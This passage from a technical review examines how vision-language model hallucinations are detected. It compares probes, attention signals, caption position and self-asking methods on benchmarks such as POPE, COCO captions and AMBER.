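If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.3 without it, the conflict is log 3, or about 1.1. A high value means the image affected the answer directly, in a way the written evidence doesn't account for.

The detector learns how these three numbers are distributed when the final answer is correct, leaving out lucky guesses that contradict the written evidence, and treats unusual combinations as signs of hallucination. On POPE's adversarial questions, the AUROCs were:

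| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Idefics2 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Linear probe on final hidden states | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Three measurements combined | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Token entropy doesn't help detect hallucinations on complete forced pairs, but on answers the models choose themselves it ranges from useful to misleading, depending on the model. For Qwen2-VL, its detection score is below 0.5 because hallucinated answers tended to have lower entropy than faithful ones. Xiong and colleagues describe the errors of Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL2 as confident and closely resembling normal answers on all three measures, which is why their detector does worse on these two models.

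A model can give a correct answer even when inferential conflict is high. In the paper's main example, Idefics2 writes that there is a motorcycle in the image, although there is only a cyclist, and then gives "No" as its final answer. The conflict is very high, but the answer is correct, perhaps because the model relied on the image instead of its own mistaken description. Detecting such a conflict helps readers judge the explanation, but it is a false alarm for anyone who needs only the yes or no.

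### Visual information that answers do not use

If a probe can find a model's errors, the model may have had the information to avoid them. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, looked for this information in the logits of the first token. LLaVA produces 32,000 of these scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. The model's answer depends only on the largest, but a linear classifier can use them all.

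On POPE, they trained classifiers on up to 1,000 other COCO images, with six questions per image. With 1,000 images, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 90.2% on the random split, from 85.9% to 89.9% on the popular split and from 83.7% to 85.3% on the adversarial split. With only 100 images, accuracy on the adversarial split fell slightly. The popular split gained most, which would be expected if the classifier had learned which objects that split uses for its absent-object questions. A better threshold for "yes" would account for some of the rest. Training a classifier on just the "Yes" and "No" logits would help show how much the other 31,998 logits contribute.

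Zhao and colleagues found a clear shortcut in another of their tasks, which was to recognise deceptive questions, such as one asking what three dogs are doing when the picture shows two. A classifier given LLaVA's logits reached an AUROC of 97.2, but one given only a CLIP encoding of the question's text reached 92.1, even though telling whether such a question is deceptive requires the picture. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the datasets were biased and suggested testing pairs of similar questions about the same image.

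They also reported that the signal weakens after the first token. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, replied that this depends on the task, because some errors appear only later in the response. Their method estimates a probability *p* that the response is reliable from the logits of each of the first ten tokens, and adds up the log odds:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

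When models counted overlapping circles, the longer method detected their errors with an average AUROC of 92.4, compared with 87.1 for the first token. On the deceptive questions, where the first token already worked well, the longer method did about as well or slightly worse. It can add little on POPE, where the first token from a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B determines its answer.

#### Missing or unused

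Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often the correct information is present when a model gets an answer wrong. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B open questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Their probe works on the image tokens inside the object's outline:

1. Pass each token's hidden state through the model's output component, which ranks every word in the vocabulary.
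2. Find the rank of the correct value, such as "red", and the share of competing values ("blue", "green") that rank below it.
3. Combine these shares over the object's tokens into one score per layer.
4. Train a logistic regression on the scores from all layers to decide whether the image tokens support the value.

A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Together, the two probes separated correct from incorrect values with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Both probes found evidence for the correct value in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's.

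The probe makes mistakes too, so Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower bound on μ, the true share of errors for which the model had the evidence. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found nothing:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{nothing found})}{P(\text{nothing found after adding noise})}$$

For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies a denominator of about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. These bounds hold only if the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. If a probe tends to report yellow for any banana, whatever the model encoded, that condition fails and the true share could be lower than the bound.

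The standard for evidence is also fairly lenient. With eight colours, "red" scores 6/7 if it outranks every competitor except "green". If the model then answers "green", the evidence for red may still count as present, even though the evidence for green was stronger.

An intervention partly supports their interpretation. Increasing attention to the object's region in every layer corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference is in the expected direction, but about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly unused evidence remained.

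Other experiments have found similar results. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies pictures in which the number of something differs from the familiar number. When Qwen models gave the familiar number, a probe at the last prompt token recovered the true number from an intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) reports that linear probes can still recover what the image shows when a caption contradicts it, even though the models' answers get worse.

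In a small 2026 experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B was shown 39 photographs without a lamp and asked whether there was a lamp in each. It said "yes" every time. Projecting the image tokens onto the vocabulary gave objects in the picture a median rank of 16 out of 32,000 words. The absent lamp had a median rank of 111, and an absent object that the question did not mention had a rank of 430. When the question instead offered a choice, such as a lamp or a dog, the model was right 77 times out of 78.

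The model evidently had information that it did not use to answer the yes-or-no question. But the same model rejected 97% of the absent objects in POPE's random split, so it doesn't always say "yes" to such questions. The constant "yes" answers here may have come from the question's wording or from its position before the image. That order also lets the question influence the image tokens, which could explain why "lamp" ranked above the unmentioned object.

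Evidence also suggests that some information is missing from the start. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests 14 frozen image encoders, and its probes recover counts well but rarely recover the complete answers to two harder tasks. A probe that succeeds may be solving the problem itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about text models, where a probe could read the two numbers in a sum and learn to add them. On a POPE question, a probe could similarly read the scene and the object's name from the hidden state and learn which objects go with which scenes.

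### From forced answers to own errors

A search found no study that trains a probe on forced answers and reports its AUROC, or its precision and recall, for detecting a model's own errors. The closest result is the flipping experiment of Wang, Jin and colleagues, which gives only the probe's overall accuracy on the model's own answers. Their probe raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 86.4% to 89.3%, whereas DHCP, which was trained on the model's own answers, raised it from 87.0% to 96.1%. The difference doesn't establish that a model's own answers make better training data, because DHCP also had 18,136 training images, compared with about 400 for the other probe, used far more detailed recordings and could learn more of the patterns in COCO's labels.

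The missing test would need no new runs of the model, because one of the two recordings in every forced pair already contains the model's own answer, provided that the forced token matches what the model would have written. The experimenter could train the probe on complete pairs from some images, then compute the AUROC on only the own-answer recordings from the remaining images, separately for "Yes" and "No". Comparing the result with the probability of the answer, and with a probe trained on own answers from the same images, would make it easier to interpret. If the score fell from 0.97 on forced pairs to about the level of the answer's probability, the probe would mostly have learned to recognise answers the model would not have given.

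## Evidence from free captions and from self-asking

When a model writes a caption, it chooses which objects to mention, and its earlier words influence its later ones. If it describes the kitchen photograph in five sentences and mentions a refrigerator in the last one, its first four sentences, about the oven, the sink and the chairs, are already part of its input at that point.

As with a model's own yes-or-no answers, each recording has no opposite to compare it with, so a detector can use anything that differs between real and hallucinated mentions, including the object's name and its place in the text. Hallucinated mentions are also a minority. In *CLOSE*, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 COCO images and mentioned 1,663 objects, with each kind counted once per image, and 431 of them (26%) were hallucinations. Across four models, the hallucinated share of mentions rose from about 3–8% in the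 first third of a caption to 21–41% in the last third.

### Detector scores on captions

Wang, Jin and colleagues tested their attention probe on both forced yes-or-no answers and captions, training a new probe for each dataset. The average AUROC was 96.95 on the yes-or-no tests and 89.52 on captions. AUPRC fell much further, from 96.98 to 77.44.

The caption figures combine two datasets. For COCO captions, each model described about 2,000 images, and word matching in the style of CHAIR labelled the objects it mentioned. M-HalDetect supplies captions of 786 images in which experts have marked the false passages. Averaging the published AUROCs over the six models gives:

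| Detector | POPE | COCO captions | M-HalDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shares | 96.5 | 94.6 | 84.4 |
| VIB-Probe | 95.1 | 93.1 | 82.8 |
| Hidden-state probe | 94.0 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| MetaToken | 92.7 | 89.8 | 80.4 |
| DHCP | 91.5 | 79.5 | 74.6 |
| Token probability | 88.1 | 52.3 | 49.2 |

On COCO captions, the attention probe scores only two points lower than on POPE, and slightly higher than its 93.3 on POPE's adversarial split. Most of the drop in AUROC comes from M-HalDetect, which differs from POPE in more than format. Its labels can mark any false passage, not just false mentions of the 80 COCO objects. Its captions were also supplied with the dataset, so most of the six models were presumably reading text another model had written.

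AUPRC falls on COCO captions mostly because errors are rarer there. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, about one object word in five is hallucinated, judging by the AUPRC of detectors that did no better than chance. If the probe's scores for real and hallucinated words follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 92.9 implies an AUPRC of about 93 on a balanced set, but about 81 when one word in five is hallucinated, which is close to the published 80.5.

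Zhang, Wu and colleagues found hallucinations harder to detect in COCO captions than in M-HalDetect, the opposite of what Wang, Jin and colleagues found. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA-1.5, VIB-Probe scored 75.2 on COCO captions and 90.0 on M-HalDetect. When Wang, Jin and colleagues ran VIB-Probe with LLaVA-1.5, it scored 91.0 on COCO captions and 82.6 on M-HalDetect. The 16-point gap on COCO captions is similar to the unexplained gaps between the two papers on AMBER.

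Wrong labels are a particular problem for newer models. According to *CLOSE*, 127 of the 440 hallucinations that the CHAIR program counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions were false positives, compared with only 9 of 431 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The program mistook the colour orange for the fruit, "seated" and "tied" for a seat and a tie, and "no dog" for a claim that there was a dog. A probe on hidden states could learn to recognise the colour word and be scored as correctly detecting a hallucination. This may have helped the two Qwen models get the highest caption scores in the comparison by Wang, Jin and colleagues, although the team labelled only nouns and so may have avoided some of the false positives.

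### Image attention in answers and in captions

Wang, Jin and colleagues found that the relationship between hallucination and a model's attention to the image reverses direction between POPE and COCO captions.

In captions, attention to the image is generally lower for hallucinated words than for accurate ones. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SVAR, a detector that adds up each word's attention to the image and flags the words with the lowest totals. It had an AUROC of 81.1 on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions.

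On yes-or-no questions, wrong answers tend to come with more attention to the image. Jayakumar and Thilak measured the attention of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 3,000 adversarial POPE questions, averaging over layers 14 to 20. The mean share of attention on the image was 0.0801 before a wrong answer and 0.0738 before a correct one. Their test statistic implies that a detector flagging the answers with the most image attention would have an AUROC of 0.64.

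Nearly all of that difference comes from questions about absent objects. The mean was 0.0833 when the model wrongly said "Yes" and 0.0700 when it correctly said "No". For present objects, the mean was almost the same for right and wrong answers (0.0780 and 0.0783). Jayakumar and Thilak suggest that the model attends more to the image when it is uncertain, as it might be when an absent object would be plausible in the scene.

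These measurements do not directly confirm the reversal. Jayakumar and Thilak recorded attention at the last token before the model's own answer, where the two members of a forced pair are identical. Wang, Jin and colleagues recorded it at the forced answer.

Caption length could explain part of the reversal. A head's attention weights add up to one, so attention to the caption leaves less for the image. A head that gives equal weight to 576 image tokens, 50 prompt tokens and all the caption tokens so far would put 91% of its attention on the image after 10 caption tokens, but only 78% after 110. Since hallucinations come late in the caption, even a head whose weights did not depend on content would put less attention on the image when they occur. Forced answers all come right after the question, so this drift cannot affect them.

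A clustering experiment by Wang, Jin and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated caption words with real words at similar positions and sorted the differences into three clusters. In one cluster, attention to the image was unusually high, in another it was unusually low, and in the third, attention to the caption was unusually high.

### A word's position as a detector

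Chen and colleagues, at Princeton University, measured how well an object's position in a caption alone predicts whether it is hallucinated. They had six models describe 5,000 COCO images, used CHAIR to label the objects, and scored each object by the number of tokens before its first mention. This detector uses neither the image nor the meaning of the text.

They compared it with seven detectors that need no training. Two use only the output probabilities, namely the improbability of the word and the entropy. The other five use internal signals:

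- Internal Confidence checks how strongly any image token predicts the word.
- Contextual Lens measures the similarity between the word's hidden state and those of the image tokens.
- GLSim combines that kind of similarity with the word's similarity to the end of the prompt.
- SVAR adds up attention to the image.
- PAS adds up attention to the caption written so far.

The AUROCs were:

| Model | Position | Position divided by caption length | Best internal signal |
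|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.0 (PAS) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 84.6 | 83.4 (PAS) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 (PAS) |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 77.8 | 81.0 (SVAR) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 79.3 (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2 | 72.7 | 80.2 (GLSim) |

On both LLaVA models, position divided by caption length beats every internal signal, although this ratio is available only after the caption is finished. On the newer models, internal signals have a clearer lead over plain position, of four to eight points.

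Using the word's improbability to detect hallucination gave an AUROC of 72.4 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas Wang, Jin and colleagues report 48.6 for what should be the same quantity. They may have counted repeated mentions, which would lower the score because a word like "refrigerator" is easy to predict once the model has already written it. Or they may have read the logits one position too late, which would produce a score near chance and could also explain their entropy scores on POPE.

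#### How much each signal depends on position

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, every internal signal except Internal Confidence correlated strongly with a word's position in the caption (the other four had rank correlations of at least 0.70). Such a correlation could arise even if a signal doesn't depend on position itself, since a good detector should give higher scores to late words if late words are more often wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the captions to test for that dependence.

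For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the sentences before the one containing the object. This moved the object to an early position, but it also removed everything the model had already written about the scene. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removed the same information but kept the object roughly where it was. Any drop in the score after deletion but not after replacement is therefore due to position.

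Position accounted for about 20% of the drop for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. The results for the attention signals make sense, because PAS adds up attention to earlier caption tokens, and there are more of those later in the caption. Word improbability moved the other way, in that deleting the earlier sentences made the objects look more suspicious by that measure, perhaps because the word fitted its new context less well.

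Chen and colleagues then kept the captions and labels but replaced each photograph with a blank grey image. A detector that checks the word against the picture should fall to chance. Internal Confidence and the two output-based detectors fell to chance or below, and Contextual Lens and GLSim fell to just above it. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS separated real from hallucinated objects about as well without the photographs as with them.

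The grey image was also used to sort the hallucinations. An error counted as language-based if the model still predicted the hallucinated word without the photograph. On those errors, internal signals beat the output-based detectors by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the errors that depended on the image, the output-based detectors did about as well as the best internal signal. The internal signals' overall advantage therefore came from words the model could predict from the preceding text alone.

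#### When the order changes

Position may predict hallucination because models usually describe large, obvious objects before small or unclear ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking for the smallest and least obvious objects first. For a fair comparison, they scored only objects that appeared in both the usual caption and the reordered one.

Hallucinations moved towards the start of the caption, and SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim now did better than both. The prompt's effect varied between models, but a person who asks an assistant to point out small hazards in a room could produce this order.

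Combining detectors helped more than choosing one of them. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, a logistic regression on position alone had an AUPRC of about 0.51. Adding SVAR and PAS raised it only to 0.53. Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim then raised it to 0.61, Internal Confidence to 0.66 and the output-based detectors to 0.71. The output-based detectors, which use only output probabilities, were the weakest on their own but contained information that the others lacked.

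#### Position and trained probes

Chen and colleagues did not test trained probes, which could also learn to use position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, position is visible in attention from the first layer, where PAS takes its measurements. Wang, Jin and colleagues found that the first quarter of the layers gave an average AUROC of 91.9 on COCO captions, but only 79.1 on POPE, where position does not help. This gap is consistent with early layers supplying a position signal, though they could also supply other clues.

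Position is unlikely to explain their whole result. Their full probe scored 92.9 on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, while position divided by length scored 84.7 in the Princeton experiment. VIB-Probe's original score of 75.2 is well below that position score. The samples differ, so a fair test would compute the position score on the same words used to score each probe.

When Wang, Jin and colleagues studied the average attention pattern, they controlled for position by matching each hallucinated word with the nearest available real word in the same caption. The pattern of differences was consistent across separate halves of the data. These results support a real difference in attention, but they don't show how well the probe detects hallucinations among words at similar positions.

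Forced answers prevent a detector from using position as a shortcut. "Yes" and "No" follow the same question at the same place, so position has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on complete pairs. However, paired forcing doesn't test a detector where most caption errors occur, after the model has written several sentences and may be building on an earlier mistake.

### Asking the model about its own caption

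Self-asking combines free captions with yes-or-no questions. The model chooses an object by mentioning it in a caption, then answers a yes-or-no question about it, which is easy to score. When answering, the model receives the image but not the caption.

*CLOSE* uses this as a detector. It adds up the exponentiated logits of all spellings of "yes", does the same for "no", and takes the share that belongs to "yes":

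$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{y \in Y} e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y \in Y} e^{z_y} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{z_n}}$$

An object is more suspicious the lower this probability. Across two models and two sets of images, the models denied between 44% and 62% of the objects they had hallucinated:

| Model | Images | Hallucinated objects denied | AUROC, self-asking | AUROC with hidden states added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
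| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | 62% | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 58% | 0.936 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | COCO | 62% | 0.941 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AMBER | 44% | 0.946 | 0.953 |

Four models denied real objects only 1% to 9% of the time. The AUROCs are far above the 72.4 that Chen and colleagues found for word improbability on LLaVA-1.5-7B, though both methods use only output probabilities. A word's probability in a caption depends on grammar, synonyms and whether the model might have mentioned something else first, while the answer to a direct question depends much more on whether the object is there.

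A model's own hallucinations also make a harder yes-or-no test than POPE. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" for 3% of the absent objects in POPE's random split and 12% in its adversarial split, according to Jayakumar and Thilak's counts. For the objects it had hallucinated in COCO captions, the rate was 38%. This is partly a selection effect, since the model's captions include only objects that the model already treats as plausible. Some supposed hallucinations may also be real objects that the annotators missed, in which case "yes" was the right answer.

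#### Why models write what they later deny

One possible cause is the caption text the model has already written. A model that has described an oven and a sink might add a refrigerator, then say there isn't one when asked about the image without the caption. *CLOSE* tested this by asking the same question again with the caption up to that point included.

The caption did push answers towards "yes", but not by much. The share of hallucinated objects that the models affirmed rose by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points, while the share for real objects changed by at most 2 points. Of the hallucinations that a model had denied when asked alone, only 14–24% became a "yes". The earlier text therefore seems to be a minor cause of these contradictions. The direct question itself may matter more, because it makes the model judge one object, whereas writing a caption only requires choosing a likely next word.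 (Adding the caption also changed the format of the conversation, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

### Thresholds for self-asking

A high AUROC does not determine which threshold to use. Rejecting the 35% of mentions with the lowest probability of "yes" requires a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B, or about 1.1 and 9.2 in log odds. Qwen gives "yes" a much higher probability for both real and hallucinated objects. This does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

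For 55% of the mentions in Qwen3-VL's AMBER captions, the probability of "yes" was so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounded it to exactly 1. A threshold meant to reject 50% of mentions rejected 90.7%, because it rejected all the tied mentions together. In double precision, it rejected 49.5%.

*CLOSE* solves the problem with ranks. It keeps the scores of earlier mentions in memory and rejects a new object if its score falls among, say, the riskiest 20% of them. The share it rejected stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the target in all 18 test runs. The method needs no labels, but it controls the number of rejections, not the number of errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated only 16.5% of the objects it mentioned on COCO, so rejecting 35% of them was bound to remove real ones, and it removed 246 of 1,083.

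A single threshold also wrongly rejects a larger share of real objects late in a caption. At a threshold that rejected 35% of all mentions, that share rose from 5–18% in the first fifth of the caption to 30–50% in the last fifth. Self-asking's AUROC was also lower in the last fifth. The question does not include the caption, so the words before the object cannot have caused these differences. Objects mentioned late are probably harder to see, as the Princeton experiment with small objects also suggests.

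### Hidden states and confident errors

No threshold on self-asking can catch a hallucination that the model affirms as confidently as a real object. This is where the linear hidden-state score in *CLOSE* helps. The system reads the hidden state at the moment the model writes the object's name, and takes its training labels from four rough signs of hallucination:

- the hidden state changes little when a grey image replaces the photograph;
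- it is unlike the hidden states of objects mentioned in other captions;
- the text has drifted away from the image since the caption began;
- a late layer is undecided about the next word.

The system treats the 12.5% of mentions with the strongest signs of hallucination as hallucinated and the 50% with the weakest as real. It then trains a classifier on these guessed labels and refines it over ten rounds. Across four models, the classifier reached 90–94% of the AUROC of a linear probe trained on true labels. Both kinds of probe worked best around the middle layers.

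The hidden-state score and self-asking make different mistakes. The score placed 68–82% of the hallucinations that the models said "yes" to in its riskiest 35%, compared with only 17–29% of the real objects they said "yes" to. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 COCO images, rejecting about 20% of mentions by self-asking alone reduced hallucinations from 431 to 210 and lost 76 of 1,232 real objects. Adding the hidden-state score at the same rejection rate left 183 hallucinations and lost 50 real objects.

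Combining the two raised AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.023, because self-asking alone already performs nearly as well. With the number of rejections held equal, the four models together let through 22 fewer hallucinations on COCO (95% interval 6 to 39). On AMBER they let through 8 fewer, which could be chance.

Some of this gain may come from the word's position in the caption. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the drift signal hardly separated real from hallucinated objects at similar positions, and worked only when early and late words were pooled. A classifier trained partly on that signal could learn that late words are more likely to be hallucinated, which is information that self-asking lacks. Combining self-asking with the word's position, without hidden states, would show how much of the gain position explains.

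Using the detector to change captions also showed that caption labels can miss hallucinations. When the system rejected an object and banned its name, the models sometimes wrote the name another way. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B replaced a nonexistent "bowl" with a "bowel". In a test on 500 AMBER images with Qwen3-VL-8B, checking only objects on the official list removed all the listed hallucinations that an AI judge had found, but the number of hallucinated objects outside the list rose from 153 to 210.

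### Using a yes-or-no probe on captions

Wang, Jin and colleagues trained separate probes for yes-or-no answers and captions. Their results show that attention shares are informative in both formats, but not that a probe trained on forced answers would work on captions. Several of their measurements suggest that the signals differ:

| Attention probe, average AUROC | POPE | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
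| Attention to the user's text only | 96.1 | 91.7 |
| Attention to the image only | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| Attention to the model's own output only | 88.5 | 91.2 |
| First quarter of the layers | 79.1 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter of the layers | 95.5 | 90.2 |

On POPE, the user's text names the object, so attention to that text can reflect a comparison between the question and the image, but a request to describe the picture names no objects. The model's output is also a single token on POPE, while a caption may be a hundred tokens long, so a probe that had learned the normal attention shares for one-word answers would classify those of almost every caption word as abnormal.

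The size of the deviations from normal attention does not carry over from POPE to captions either. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.89 to 0.68 for Qwen3-VL-8B. With the log ratios that the final detector uses, the caption AUROCs were 0.46 and 0.31, so hallucinated words deviated less from the average than real ones. Only the full pattern across heads remained informative in both formats. Averaging the heads within each layer lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by ten points on COCO captions but only two on POPE.

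A direct test would be to train a probe on forced POPE answers, freeze it, and apply it to the object words in captions of other images. This would require adjusting for the difference in average attention between captions and forced answers, and comparing the result with a baseline that uses only position. Training the probe on captions and testing it on forced answers would prevent it from using position as a shortcut during evaluation.

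Self-asking offers an easier test because the probe is not applied to caption text. For every object the model mentions, the experimenter would ask the model whether the object is in the image, force the answer "Yes" and apply the probe at that token. The forced answer is false exactly when the object is a hallucination. This would test the probe on errors the model really made, but in the same format as the probe's training data. The probe would have to exceed the AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 that the probability of "yes" already achieves without training.
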